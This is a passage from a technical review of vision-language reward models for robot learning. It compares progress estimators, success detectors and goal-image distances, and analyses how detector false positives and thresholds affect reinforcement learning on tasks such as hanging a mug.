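VLAC was at chance, and GVL's result is within the range that guessing could produce. Tan and colleagues attribute these results to single-camera models losing sight of objects, for example when the gripper covers a block. But their own single-camera model did far better, so this may be only part of the reason. That model matched GPT-5 exactly, so Robo-Dopamine beat GPT-5 only with the extra cameras.

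How they turned curves into verdicts also matters. They counted an attempt as a success under the same rule as in the SARM test, which requires a final score above 0.8 and an average above 0.6 over the last third. They counted any other attempt as a partial success if its average over the whole attempt was at least 0.4, and as a failure otherwise.

These cutoffs assume that every estimator uses the scale in the same way. If an estimator gave every success a final score of 0.75 and every other attempt less than 0.5, its scores would separate successes from other attempts perfectly, but the cutoffs would classify no attempt as a success. VLAC's 33.9% therefore shows that its curves fail under these cutoffs, but the curves could still contain information about success. An ROC-AUC on the same attempts would have measured how well the scores separate successes from other attempts without depending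 on a particular cutoff.

The rule can also misclassify an attempt whose progress curve is correct. If progress rises steadily from 0 to 0.6 and the recording stops, the average is 0.3 and the attempt counts as a failure. If the recording continues for the same length of time while the robot stands still, the average becomes 0.45 and the attempt counts as a partial success. If a robot stays at 0.2 for nine-tenths of the attempt and then hangs the mug, the attempt counts as a failure because the average is only about 0.24.

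Three-way accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but for success detection, calling a partial success a success is much worse than calling it a failure. Robo-Dopamine's best model made 13 errors, and the published accuracy doesn't show how many were false successes. Its precision could be anywhere from 82% (60/73), if all of them were, to 100%, if none were.

### The same models in different papers

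Results for the same model vary widely between papers. The table compares VOC figures from each method's developers with figures from another group. The figures in the last column come from *Robometer*'s tests on new scenes, except the one for Robometer itself, which comes from Chen and colleagues.

| Estimator | Developers' VOC | Another group's VOC |
|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| VLAC, 8B | 0.71 | 0.17 |
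| TOPReward, 8B | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 8B | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Robometer, 4B | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Every model did worse when others tested it than when its developers did, partly because the tests differed. The developers' figures for GVL and VLAC are from RT-1, a robot dataset with clear views. GVL is a way of prompting a VLM, and *Robometer* ran it with GPT-5 mini instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Robo-Dopamine normally receives a goal image, which *Robometer* withheld so that all the models had the same inputs.

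*Robometer* also measures VOC differently, as a Pearson correlation, which is lower when a curve isn't straight, even if it always rises. That difference doesn't explain TOPReward's drop, because Chen and colleagues also measured a Pearson correlation on their own data and found 0.915. The prompt format may be the cause. When they wrapped the question in the template that chat models normally use, TOPReward's VOC fell from 0.945 to 0.500 with the same VLM.

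A low VOC is also hard to interpret, because the cause may be the estimator, the camera view or the attempt itself. GVL's average VOC on DROID, a large dataset of household robot tasks, was −0.01. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign of poor data quality, and found bad camera angles and hidden objects in the low-scoring videos. But Zhai and colleagues measured a VOC of 0.92 for VLAC on DROID. Having trained on DROID would have helped VLAC, but its score still shows that most of the videos contain enough information to put the frames in order.

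*Robometer* includes a failure-detection test with 30 successful and 70 failed attempts, on which Robometer had an average F1 of 0.81 and VLAC had 0.16. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If failures are the class to detect, a program that labels every attempt a failure has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.82 over the whole set. Robometer's 0.81 is the best result of the models tested, but it is less impressive when compared with that baseline.

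### Changing the instruction

A progress curve may look perfect even when the robot hangs the wrong mug. *Robometer* reports that RoboReward often gave its top score when a robot had picked up the wrong object. One way to test for this error is to score the same video with a different instruction.

Chen and colleagues took final videos from 20 tasks and scored each under all 20 instructions. They rescaled the table of scores until every row and column summed to 1, and measured the average share that went to the correct instruction. An estimator that ignored the instruction would get 0.05. TOPReward got 0.420 with the 8B model and 0.376 with the 32B model, and Robometer got 0.149.

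The test shows that all three respond to the instruction, but the size of the gap may be misleading. Suppose an estimator gives 0.9 to every correct pairing and 0.3 to every wrong one. The correct instruction always scores highest, yet its share is only 0.9/(0.9 + 19 × 0.3) = 0.14. When scores must lie between 0 and 1, the correct pairing can't get a large share unless the wrong ones score close to 0. Log-probabilities cover a far wider range. It would be fairer to compare the fraction of videos for which the correct instruction scores highest.

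TOPReward's raw score gives a simpler check. On the 150 successful episodes, replacing the instruction with one from another task lowered the average score from −1.68 to −5.04, which makes "True" about 29 times less likely. A score that tracked only elapsed time would not have changed. But an instruction from another task is easy to reject, because nothing in the video may match it. A detector can reject "fold the towel" for a mug video and still count the mug task as done when the mug is on the peg but the gripper is still closed.

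### Grading the end of an attempt

RoboRewardBench, the test set that Lee and colleagues built alongside RoboReward, includes such near misses. It has 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot. The evaluator gives each video a single grade for its final state, from 1 to 5 on the scale described earlier, so a smooth progress curve doesn't improve the evaluator's score. A person checked every label, and Lee and colleagues discarded any that the video didn't support.

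Of the 22 VLMs tested, RoboReward's 8B model had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.665 grades, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. GPT-5's error was 0.811, Gemini 3 Pro's was 0.851, and the weakest model's was 1.607. Errors also varied widely between sources. GPT-5's was 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another.

Many of the failures in the test set are artificial and were made the same way as those in RoboReward's training data, so the 1,000 test videos of real policies are the more demanding comparison. Training lowered the 8B model's error only from 0.847 to 0.768 on those videos, compared with a drop from 0.894 to 0.660 on the other sources.

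*Robo2Process* (2026) later showed the same split more sharply. After both RoboReward models were trained further on questions about contact, motion and stages of a task, overall error fell from 0.845 to 0.457 for the 4B model and from 0.665 to 0.426 for the 8B model. On the real policy attempts, the 4B model's error fell only from 1.089 to 1.046, and the 8B model's rose slightly, from 0.996 to 1.018. The starting errors on those attempts are higher than the 0.806 and 0.768 that Lee and colleagues report for the same models, so the two evaluations must differ in some way.

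Mean absolute error doesn't separately measure how well a model detects success. If a near miss deserves a 4, grades of 5 and 3 are equally large errors, but only a 5 would count it as a success. The measure is still useful for choosing a reward model. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained on its rewards.

*Robo2Process* also includes its own benchmark, which tests shorter stretches of an attempt. The table shows the best of 16 models that hadn't trained on its data.

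| Question | Chance | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this step in its early, middle or late part? | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| What is the order of these three frames? | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Which of these two frames came first? | 50% | 53.4% |
| Will this attempt succeed? | 50% | 62.5% |

The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer their makers' strongest, so current models may do better. Targeted training raised the first result to about 45%, but did not raise accuracy at ordering three frames above chance.

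Qwen3-VL 8B, the VLM TOPReward used to reach a VOC of 0.942, put three frames in order only 15.9% of the time. The tasks differ, since TOPReward covers a whole attempt, always shows the frames in order, and uses a probability instead of a written answer. Still, the contrast suggests that a VLM can produce a high VOC over a whole attempt and judge small steps very poorly. The end of a task, when the gripper opens and the mug either stays on the peg or falls, is one of these small steps.

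### What a claim of success detection requires

The test set has to contain failures, and they should come from the kind of policy that the detector will judge. It should include near misses and attempts at the wrong task, because these are the failures most likely to get high progress scores. The score has to be on one scale for all attempts and available when the robot needs it, which rules out rescaling each episode afterward. ROC-AUC can then measure how well the score separates successes from failures.

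Using a detector also requires choosing a threshold on attempts outside the test set and measuring precision and recall at that threshold. Precision depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a detector accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If half of all attempts succeed, its precision is 90%. If only 5% succeed, as may happen early in training, it accepts on average 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures per 100 attempts, so its precision is 32%. Most of the attempts it rewards are then failures, even though the detector hasn't changed.

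If the detector also decides when to end an attempt, it has to check for success many times per attempt instead of once. If each check on a failed attempt has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting success, and errors are independent, 63% of failed attempts would have at least one false alarm in 100 checks. Neighboring frames tend to share their errors, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a test that scores only complete videos can't measure it. The evaluation has to run the detector throughout each attempt and count how often it stops the robot before the task is done.

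## What does a separate success detector add?

While a progress estimator guides a robot during an attempt, a success detector can end the attempt, give the reward for finishing, and label the recording as a success or a failure. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) use detectors for all three jobs, with no progress estimate, in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*. Their robots learn fast-moving tasks, such as picking a block off a rotating plate. When the detector detects success, the robot gets a reward of 1 and the attempt ends. If time runs out, the reward is 0 and the attempt counts as a failure. Part of the policy then learns by imitating only the successful attempts.

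A detector can also supply the end value that summed progress judgments lack. In the earlier example with 400 comparisons, the total was typically 0.8 too high, give or take 0.4. If the attempt started at 0 and a detector correctly reports that it finished, the curve must end at 1. Adjusting all 400 steps equally to make the total 1 removes a constant bias and reduces the scatter, which is now largest in the middle of the attempt, at s√n/2 = 0.2.

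This correction works only for attempts that succeed, because a report of "not finished" fits any score below 1. A false report of success also distorts the whole curve. If the detector wrongly reports success when the mug is only lined up with a peg, after progress has risen steadily to 0.6, the correction raises the score at the halfway point from 0.3 to 0.5.

### From example pictures to questions

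In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to detect success by telling pictures of the finished task, supplied by a person, apart from the states the robot visits. If the classifier never changed, the robot could find odd states that the classifier wrongly accepts. Their method, VICE, therefore keeps retraining the classifier, using states the policy recently visited as negative examples.

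In the simplest version of this scheme, with equal numbers of examples on both sides, the ideal output for a state is

g / (g + q),

where g is how common the state is among the example pictures and q is how common it is among the robot's own states. If the robot often leaves the mug leaning against the rack and no example shows this, the output falls toward 0. But finished states also become negative examples once the robot starts to succeed. When they are equally common on both sides, the ideal output for a correctly hung mug is 0.5. The output can guide training, but its meaning shifts as the policy improves.

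Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) replaced the task-specific classifier with a vision-language model (VLM) in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. In their format, SuccessVQA, the VLM watches a video clip and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robot has hung the mug on the rack. Because the question names the task, one model can serve many tasks. They trained Flamingo, a VLM, on labeled clips from a simulated household, a real robot and first-person videos of people. In the first two settings, it handled new wording and changes to the scene better than task-specific detectors did. Unfamiliar videos of people remained difficult.

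### Where the labels change from no to yes

VLAC has a similar output, the done signal, which predicts from a single image whether the task is finished. Zhai and colleagues trained it on successful demonstrations. Frames from the first 80% of a video are labeled 0, and frames from the last 5% are labeled 1. The frames in between get no label, because the exact moment of completion is hard to determine across so many data sources. Each training sample pairs a finished frame with an unfinished one from the same video, so the model can't use the background to tell them apart.

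These labels are poor near the end of the mug task. In a 100-frame demonstration where the gripper opens over the last two frames, frames 96, 97 and 98 are labeled 1 even though the gripper is still closed on the mug. The unfinished examples all come from before frame 80, so none shows the robot about to let go. If the camera keeps running after the mug is hanging, the positive labels become more accurate, but the negative examples still leave out the last steps.

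*Robometer* places the boundary more carefully. By default, it counts only the last frame of a demonstration as a success. For data sources where people usually kept recording after the task was done, it sets one cutoff for the whole source, at the point where nine of the ten videos checked were finished. These cutoffs range from 70% to 100% of a video's length. Every frame after the cutoff counts as a success, and frames shortly before it get no label. By design, about one video in ten finishes after the cutoff, so some frames that show an unfinished task are still labeled as successes.

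The success output can also overstate the probability of success, because finished frames are rare and the training loss gives the rarer class more weight. Each training video has eight frames, so a video with one positive frame has seven negatives. If the weighting makes the two classes count equally, an output of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1 in a balanced set. Where only one frame in eight shows a success, the odds fall to 1.5 to 7, which is a probability of 18%. Robometer used 0.6 as the threshold for ending attempts on a real robot, which may be a good threshold even though it doesn't mean the task is 60% likely to be complete.

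Training the success output also slightly improved the progress scores. Without it, the rank correlation between final scores and attempt quality fell from 0.64 to 0.60 on videos of new scenes, and the gap between successes and failures fell from 0.32 to 0.27. However, the success labels depend on progress labels, which most failed attempts don't have, so real failures seem to influence the success output mainly through the network it shares with the other outputs.

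VLAC's progress judgment and done signal come from the same network, so glare that makes a mug appear to hang from the peg can make both wrong. Dong and colleagues instead wrote a rule for each task. For the rotating-plate task, the rule requires the gripper to be above a set height and more than about half closed for five control steps in a row. As described, the rule doesn't check that the block is in the gripper, so a robot that lifted a closed, empty gripper would also pass. The trained policy evidently didn't learn to do this, because a human observer confirmed that it picked up the block in all 30 test attempts.

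### Declaring success from progress itself

Tan and colleagues declare success when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so they don't build a separate detector. They also use this estimate as the potential that guides the robot, so one error can affect both the guidance and the success decision. Suppose the estimator returns 0.96 when the mug leans against the outside of the peg. The potential guides the robot to that position, and crossing the threshold then gives it a reward of 1 and ends the attempt.

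With a correct separate detector, the potential would still draw the robot there, but the robot would get no success reward. If the final potential is also 0, the mistake would only slow learning.

Even with a perfect estimator, the score can also cross the threshold too early, because of how the progress scale is built. People divide each demonstration at important moments, and every segment gets an equal share of the scale. If the mug task has four segments, the last one runs from 0.75 to 1. Within a segment the score rises evenly with time, so it reaches the 0.95 threshold after 80% of the last segment. If that segment has 50 frames and the gripper opens in the last two, success is declared at frame 40, while the gripper is still closed.

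Tan and colleagues offer an optional safeguard for unfamiliar states. It compares the progress estimate based on the start, F, with the one based on the goal, B. Their relative disagreement is d = |B − F| / m, where m is the mean of the two, and each update to the progress estimate is multiplied by the weight

w = exp(−αd²).

With α = 20, the simulation setting, estimates of 0.97 and 0.93 give a weight of 0.97, so the update is applied almost in full. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 give a weight of about 0.001, so the running estimate barely changes. This keeps the estimate from suddenly and wrongly showing the task as finished when the two comparisons disagree. It doesn't help when both are wrong in the same way, which is likely if the cameras can't see the gap between the handle and the peg.

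Tan and colleagues report 92.8% accuracy for judging completed attempts, but this is weak evidence of how accurate the threshold is during training. Their test used a different rule and looked at each attempt only once, whereas in training a single score of 0.95 at any moment is enough to count as a success.

### Checking at every frame

Small error rates add up when a detector runs throughout an attempt. Suppose the false alarm rate is 1% per frame and errors are independent. With 100 checks, 63% of failed attempts count as successes, as calculated earlier. With 200 checks, the share rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%.

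How rare false alarms need to be depends on the policy. If π is the share of attempts that succeed, s the share of successes that the detector accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts, then

precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

With π = 0.05, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, precision is only 32%, as in the earlier example. For 90% precision, f must fall to about 0.5% per attempt. If the detector checks 200 frames and its errors are independent, it can raise one false alarm in about 38,000 unfinished frames. Once the policy succeeds half the time, f = 0.1 is enough for 90% precision. A detector therefore has to be most accurate at the start of training, when the robot's behavior is also least like the demonstrations.

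A common remedy is to require several positive frames in a row. Dong and colleagues require five for picking up a block and ten for balancing a ball on a plate. How well this works depends on why the detector makes mistakes. The table shows how many failed attempts of 200 frames each rule would accept with two detectors, both wrong on 1% of frames where the task is unfinished. The first makes independent errors. The second is wrong for 20 frames in a row in one out of ten failed attempts, perhaps because the arm hides the gap between the mug and the peg, and makes no errors in the others.

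| Rule | Independent errors | Errors in runs of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive frame | 87% | 10% |
| Five positive frames in a row | almost 0% | 10% |
| Positive last frame | 1% | 1% |

Requiring five positives in a row eliminates independent errors but not long ones. At 30 steps per second, five steps last only a sixth of a second, and a hidden gap or a reflection can easily mislead the detector for longer. The rule also tests whether the result is stable. A ball that rolls across the center of the plate hasn't been balanced, even if one frame shows it in the right place.

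Requiring five positive frames in a row usually adds little delay. If a detector recognizes a finished state in 90% of frames, with independent errors, it needs about seven frames on average. But if the arm blocks the camera's view of the hanging mug, the detector may never report success.

Asking a VLM the same question in several ways has a similar limitation, because every prompt uses the same model and the same picture. Suppose each of three prompts wrongly accepts 10% of failures. A majority vote would accept only 2.8% if the errors were independent, but 5.8% if half of each prompt's errors came from pictures that the model misjudges under every prompt and the rest were independent. Adding more prompts would reduce the errors caused by wording, but the rate would never fall below 5%.

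Checking only the last frame does best in the table because the errors in the table are equally likely at any time. But a robot often gets stuck in a near miss until time runs out, so a detector that mistakes a mug in a closed gripper for a hanging mug will make the same mistake in the last frame. Waiting until the end also gives the robot time to knock a correctly hung mug off the rack, and it prevents the detector from starting the next stage of a longer task.

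### Which mistakes cost more?

False positives that occur at random are less harmful than they seem. If the reward is 1 whenever the detector accepts an attempt, the average reward of a policy that succeeds with probability π is

πs + (1 − π)f = f + π(s − f).

This rises with π as long as s is larger than f. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it rises by 80% of any increase in the true success rate. Training gets slower and noisier, but the best policy is still the one that succeeds most often.

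This changes when some failures are easier to mistake for success than others. Take a detector that accepts 90% of hanging mugs, 70% of mugs held on the peg in a closed gripper, and 1% of dropped mugs. A policy that hangs the mug 60% of the time and otherwise drops it earns an average reward of 0.54. A policy that always holds the mug on the peg without letting go earns 0.70 but never succeeds. The first policy would have to succeed about 78% of the time to earn more. The detector's average error on failures could still look low in a test with few near misses.

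Missed successes mostly reduce the number of successful attempts the robot can learn from. If a policy succeeds in 5 out of 100 attempts and the detector misses half of those successes, only two or three remain. A detector that always misses one type of success, such as those where the mug's handle faces away from the camera, discourages the robot from using that solution. The robot can still learn another solution if there is one the detector recognizes.

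False positives do more harm when the robot imitates accepted attempts, because it then copies failures, and when they end the attempt. In the experiments with Robometer on a single-stage task, the robot received −1 at every step and 0 on success, plus the current progress score. If it has gripped the wrong mug by step 100 and its progress score stays at 0.3, each further step gives a reward of −0.7, for a total of −98 by the limit of 240 steps, before discounting. A false report of success avoids almost all of that penalty, whereas the reward for the successful step itself is at most 1.

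The same formula reduces the penalty when the detector misses a success. If the mug is hanging and the progress score is 1, the score cancels the penalty, so the robot's reward is 0 at each step until the detector responds. Without the progress score, the reward would be -1 at each step.

### Errors on real attempts

The experiments in *Robometer* also counted detector errors during training. The robot had to take a bowl out of a cluttered dish rack and put it on the table. One run ended each attempt when Robometer's success probability rose above 0.6, and the other when RoboReward gave its top grade of 5.

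| Detector | True successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

Only 12% of the attempts that RoboReward accepted were real successes, lower than the policy's 20% success rate before training. One likely reason is that a false alarm ends an attempt that might still have succeeded. Many false alarms came from the error noted earlier, giving a top grade for handling the wrong object.

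Robometer's record is much better, but it covers only 18 accepted attempts. Even with no mistakes in those 18, the true share of failures among the attempts it accepts could be as high as 15%. The counts also leave out missed successes. Since each detector judged the policy it was training, the two judged different attempts.

A task with two stages produced clearer near misses. The robot had to put a corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on, and the starting policy often dropped the corn beside the pot. RoboReward often gave these attempts a 5, which moved the robot on to the lid stage and reduced its penalty from 2 to 1 per step. Each false success therefore increased the robot's reward even before it touched the lid. After training, the policy dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack. Robometer rarely accepted such attempts.

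General-purpose VLMs make this kind of mistake too. In their three-way test of completed attempts, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often classified near misses as successes. The paper doesn't count these errors separately, so their rate is unknown.

### Combining a detector with progress

The simplest combination accepts an attempt only if the detector outputs yes and the progress score is high. Suppose each test alone accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If their errors are independent, the combination accepts 81% of successes and only 1% of failures. If both tests make the same errors, it still accepts 10% of failures. Two outputs of the same network probably fall between these extremes, so the real gain has to be measured. A rule based on the gripper's position, or a test that uses a second camera, is more likely to make different errors.

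A detector can also override a failure flag based on the progress curve. *Robometer* calculates the correlation between progress and time over a short window, usually five frames, and flags a failure when the correlation falls below −0.5. The attempt counts as a success if no window triggers the flag or if the success output reaches 0.5.

The success output matters here because a flat curve can also trigger the flag. If progress is constant and each score has independent, normally distributed noise, the correlation over five frames falls below −0.5 about 20% of the time. That helps the rule catch a stalled robot, but progress changes alone can't distinguish a stalled robot from one that has hung the mug and is waiting. The rule would flag the waiting robot too if the success output didn't overrule it.

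Robometer used this rule in the failure-detection test described earlier, which counted partly successful attempts as failures. The table gives the average error rates over seven tasks.

| Model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 0% |
| RoboReward, 4B | 31% | 37% |
| Robometer, 4B | 23% | 30% |
| VLAC, 8B | 5% | 90% |

In the published F1 scores from the same test, Robometer's 0.81 seems to be for detecting failures and VLAC's 0.16 for detecting successes. With 70 failures and 30 successes, VLAC's rates give an F1 of about 0.16 for detecting successes and 0.81 for detecting failures. Robometer's rates give about 0.63 and 0.81, respectively. VLAC still detects success poorly, since it rejects nearly every real success, but the two models have almost the same F1 for detecting failures.

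At these rates, Robometer's rule would also be a risky source of training labels. It would accept about 37 of these 100 attempts as successes, and about 16 of those would be failures. That is far worse than its 18 correct reports on the bowl task. One difference is that this rule accepts an attempt unless something looks wrong, whereas the training run required a positive report of success. Difficulty also varied by task. For towel folding, the rule accepted 46% of failures and rejected 44% of successes, which is close to guessing.

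### What yes or no leaves out

Even a correct detector gives no credit for partial work, so a near miss gets the same reward of 0 as an attempt that never touched the mug. If a policy succeeds in 1% of its attempts, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts contain no success. In that case, every attempt gets a 0, and the robot can't use the detector's rewards to tell which attempts were better.

Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by first training the policy on demonstrations and starting reinforcement learning only once it succeeds about 30% of the time. At that rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3%, so the robot regularly has both successes and failures to compare. Their results show that a detector can be enough when the policy already succeeds fairly often, but not that it could guide a robot that almost never finishes the task.

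A detector also needs someone to decide what counts as finished. Dong and colleagues list having to design a detector for every task as a limitation of their method. A VLM reduces that work, but the instruction "put the mug on the rack" doesn't specify whether the robot has to let go. Some requirements also aren't visible. The Robometer paper notes that the model has no direct information about contact forces or how secure a grasp is, so it can miss a failure until the effects appear on camera. For example, a mug hanging by the edge of its handle may look correctly placed in every frame until it falls.

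## What does a goal image add?

A goal image, a picture of the finished scene, can show whether the robot has to let go of the mug. If the gripper in the picture is open and withdrawn, a gripper that still holds the mug doesn't match. The pictured state also defines a progress of 1. If a picture of the start defines 0, an estimator can place the current state between the two without adding up earlier judgments.

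### Distance to the goal image

The simplest comparison measures how far the current picture is from the goal image. Since pixel differences are a poor guide to progress, a neural network can turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the distance between two lists replaces the distance between two pictures:

d(s) = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖,

where φ(s) is the embedding of the current picture and φ(g) that of the goal image.

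*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) trains such a network, VIP, on videos of people doing everyday tasks. Training treats the last frame of each clip as the goal and gives a penalty of 1 to every step before it. The ideal distance is then 1 plus γ times the distance one frame later, so it is a discounted count of the remaining steps. With γ = 0.98, a frame 50 steps from the goal would have a distance of about 32. The method needs no record of actions, so ordinary video is enough.

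VIP's reward for each step is the fall in distance to the goal image, d(s) − d(s′). When these rewards are summed, errors in the distances for pictures between the first and last cancel, as they do whenever the reward is the change in a score of single states. The goal image adds a fixed end point, because its distance to itself is 0 whatever the network has learned. Dividing the total fall in distance by the starting distance gives a progress score, 1 − d(s)/d(s₀). If the distance falls from 30 to 12, progress is 0.6.

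In practice, no later picture matches the goal image exactly, because the light changes or the mug hangs at a slightly different angle. Someone still has to decide how close a match counts as success. A picture of the mug in a closed gripper may also be closer to the goal image than a picture of the mug hanging properly in different light.

The reward also defines what the robot is trying to do. It can be rewritten as

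[d(s) − γd(s′)] − (1 − γ)d(s′).

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping with −d as the potential, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The rest of the reward is a penalty at every step for the remaining distance. The robot's real objective is therefore to make the scene resemble the goal image and keep it that way. There is no separate success reward to correct for a misleading picture.

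Ma and colleagues tested VIP on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, each seen from three camera positions. A planner tried sequences of movements in the simulator and favored those with the highest reward. With VIP, it succeeded about 30% of the time, and up to 44% when it could try more sequences. With embeddings from other networks, trying more sequences often made the results worse, which suggests that the planner was finding states that scored well without being close to the goal.

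The real-robot experiments used policies trained from about 20 demonstrations per task. One version was trained to imitate every step equally, and the other to give more weight to steps that brought the picture closer to the goal image. Each policy was tested in ten trials.

| Task | Equal weights | Weighted by VIP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% |
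| Place a toy melon | 10% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% |

The gains are large even for so few trials. But all the training data came from demonstrations, so the experiment tests whether the distance identifies useful movements, not whether it detects a finished task. The camera viewpoint also matters. VIP's reward closely followed a hand-written reward from at least one of the three viewpoints in 8 of the 12 kitchen tasks, but from none of them in the other four.

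*LIV* (2023) extends VIP to goals described in words. It trains the embeddings of an image and a matching description to be close together, and those of mismatched pairs to be far apart, so the current image can be compared with either a goal image or a sentence.

### Three comparisons by a VLM

An embedding distance has no way to ask which differences matter for the task at hand. A VLM that also reads the instruction can, at least in principle, ignore a moved shadow and notice a closed gripper. In Robo-Dopamine, Tan and colleagues show the model the instruction, reference pictures of the start and the finished task, and the two states to compare. The model answers with a hop, the change in progress relative to the distance left or already covered. They use it to make three estimates of progress in the current state s:

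- The *incremental* estimate applies the hop from the previous state to the previous progress value.
- The *start* estimate is Φ_F(s) = H(start, s).
- The *goal* estimate is Φ_B(s) = 1 + H(goal, s).

The formulas for the start and goal are simple because a hop from either end is a share of the whole scale. From the start, the distance left is 1, so the hop equals progress. From the goal, the distance covered is 1, so the hop equals progress minus 1. For the mug lined up with a peg, the correct hops are 0.6 from the start and −0.4 from the goal, and both give a progress of 0.6. If the previous state was at 0.5, the correct incremental hop is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which also gives 0.6. The final estimate is the average of the three progress estimates.

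In the earlier example, the robot never moved, but 300 false hops of +0.01 raised its incremental estimate to 0.95. If the start and goal estimates both correctly stay at 0, the average of the three estimates is 0.95/3 = 0.32, far below the threshold for success.

In fact the error should be much smaller than that. As Tan and colleagues write the formula, the incremental step starts from the previous average, not from the previous incremental estimate. Xu and colleagues define the same recursion explicitly in Robo-Dopamine 2.0. For the motionless robot, each new average f′ is

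f′ = [f + 0.01(1 − f) + 0 + 0] / 3,

which settles at about 0.005. The drift never builds up, because the other two estimates pull the running value back at every step. Small, correct steps cut an old error of 0.3 to about 0.1, then 0.03, then 0.01.

The chain of increments still helps by smoothing out noise. Suppose the start and goal estimates each have an independent error of 0.1 in every frame, and the incremental hops are accurate. Averaging only the start and goal estimates leaves an error of 0.07, while the full recursion leaves 0.05. But the recursion doesn't reduce a bias that both estimates share. If both overstate the mug's progress by 0.1 in every frame, the running average is also 0.1 too high, because each incremental step starts from a value that already contains the bias.

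### Why did the anchored estimates do worse alone?

The estimate that drifts did better alone than either estimate that doesn't, which is surprising given the advantages of comparing against fixed pictures. In the experiment on three real tasks described earlier, policies trained on it averaged 70.0% success, compared with 65.7% for the start estimate and 62.5% for the goal estimate. If each task had 20 trials, as in Tan and colleagues' generalization test, each average would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the order of the three could be chance. The improvement to 85.0% from combining all three estimates is more convincing.

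If the order is real, the most likely reason is that a policy learns from changes between neighboring states, and drift barely affects those. Suppose an incremental judgment is off by 0.02, while a start or goal estimate is off by 0.1. A reward based on the difference between two start estimates is then off by about 0.14, seven times as much. Judgments over long distances are probably also harder. Late in the task, the current picture differs from the start in so many ways that it is hard to tell 0.8 from 0.9. The goal estimate has the same problem early on, when an untrained policy most needs guidance.

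Rounding adds to the problem because the model returns whole percentages, so the start and goal estimates can change only in steps of 0.01. An incremental hop is a percentage of the distance left, so at a progress of 0.9 a 1% hop is a step of only 0.001. The incremental estimate can therefore change in much finer steps as the handle settles on the peg.

A single anchored estimate is also more vulnerable to false success. If glare makes the lined-up mug look like it is hanging, the goal estimate may jump from 0.6 to 1.0, and the robot immediately gets its success reward. When all three estimates are averaged, the same mistake raises progress only to about 0.73.

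Every query includes the reference picture of the finished task, even in the incremental version, so the experiment doesn't measure what a goal image adds. Measuring that would require training policies with the same model but without the picture.

### When the start and goal estimates disagree

During training, a robot reaches many states that the reward model has never seen. Tan and colleagues argue that the start and goal estimates should roughly agree in familiar states and diverge in unfamiliar ones. Their optional safeguard, described earlier as a check on false success, gives each update a weight w that shrinks as d grows, where d is the gap between the two estimates divided by their mean, m. The new progress value is

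Φₜ = Φₜ₋₁ + (w/2)(m − Φₜ₋₁ + Δ),

where Δ is the incremental change. At w = 0 the value doesn't move. At w = 1 it lands halfway between m and the incremental estimate, so the incremental judgment counts for half instead of a third.

Because d is relative to the mean, the same gap has very different effects at different stages. At the sensitivity used in simulation, a gap of 0.1 between the two estimates gives these weights:

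| Mean estimate m | Weight w |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 |

Tan and colleagues chose this because they consider precise guidance critical early in a task, but a frozen estimate gives no guidance. If the start estimate is 0 and the goal estimate is 0.02, then d = 2 and the weight is effectively zero, despite the small difference. When the robot grips the mug, estimates of 0.2 and 0.3 give a weight of 0.04, so a real advance receives almost no reward.

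Freezing the running value also lets the robot keep credit that it should lose. If the mug falls when progress is at 0.6, lands in a position the model has never seen, and the estimates disagree, the running value stays near 0.6.

The safeguard also can't detect errors that the two estimates share. The experiment on three real tasks didn't test this weighting, so its practical benefit is uncertain.

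In Robo-Dopamine 2.0, the two estimates depend on each other more directly. Its scale runs down to −1 for failed states, and a negative start comparison marks the current state as failed, which changes how the method converts the goal comparison into a progress value. Suppose the robot has lined up an empty gripper with the peg, a state labeled −0.6. The correct hop from the goal is −0.8, because the state lies 1.6 below the goal on a scale 2 units long. If the start comparison is negative, the method recovers 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. If the start comparison is wrongly just above 0, the method instead calculates 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so both estimates are positive for a failed state.

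### Pictures or words?

Most progress models take their goal in words, which are easy to supply. Zhang and colleagues note that words can leave out physical details, especially in long tasks with many parts. AgiBot's *Act2Goal* (2026) demonstrates a robot policy on tasks where a picture is a more natural instruction than words, such as copying a word onto a whiteboard or arranging a dessert on a plate.

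There is little evidence on whether goal images produce better rewards than written goals. Ma and colleagues compared GVL with LIV on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets, using a written instruction as the goal where the dataset had one and the video's last frame where it didn't. GVL ordered the frames better than LIV with both kinds of goal. But the two kinds of goal were used on different datasets, so these results don't show whether images work better than text.

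The last frame of the same video is also an unrealistically good goal image. It has the same camera, layout and lighting as the frames under test, and LIV's distance at the final frame is always 0 because that frame is compared with itself. A robot in training has to use an image from another occasion.

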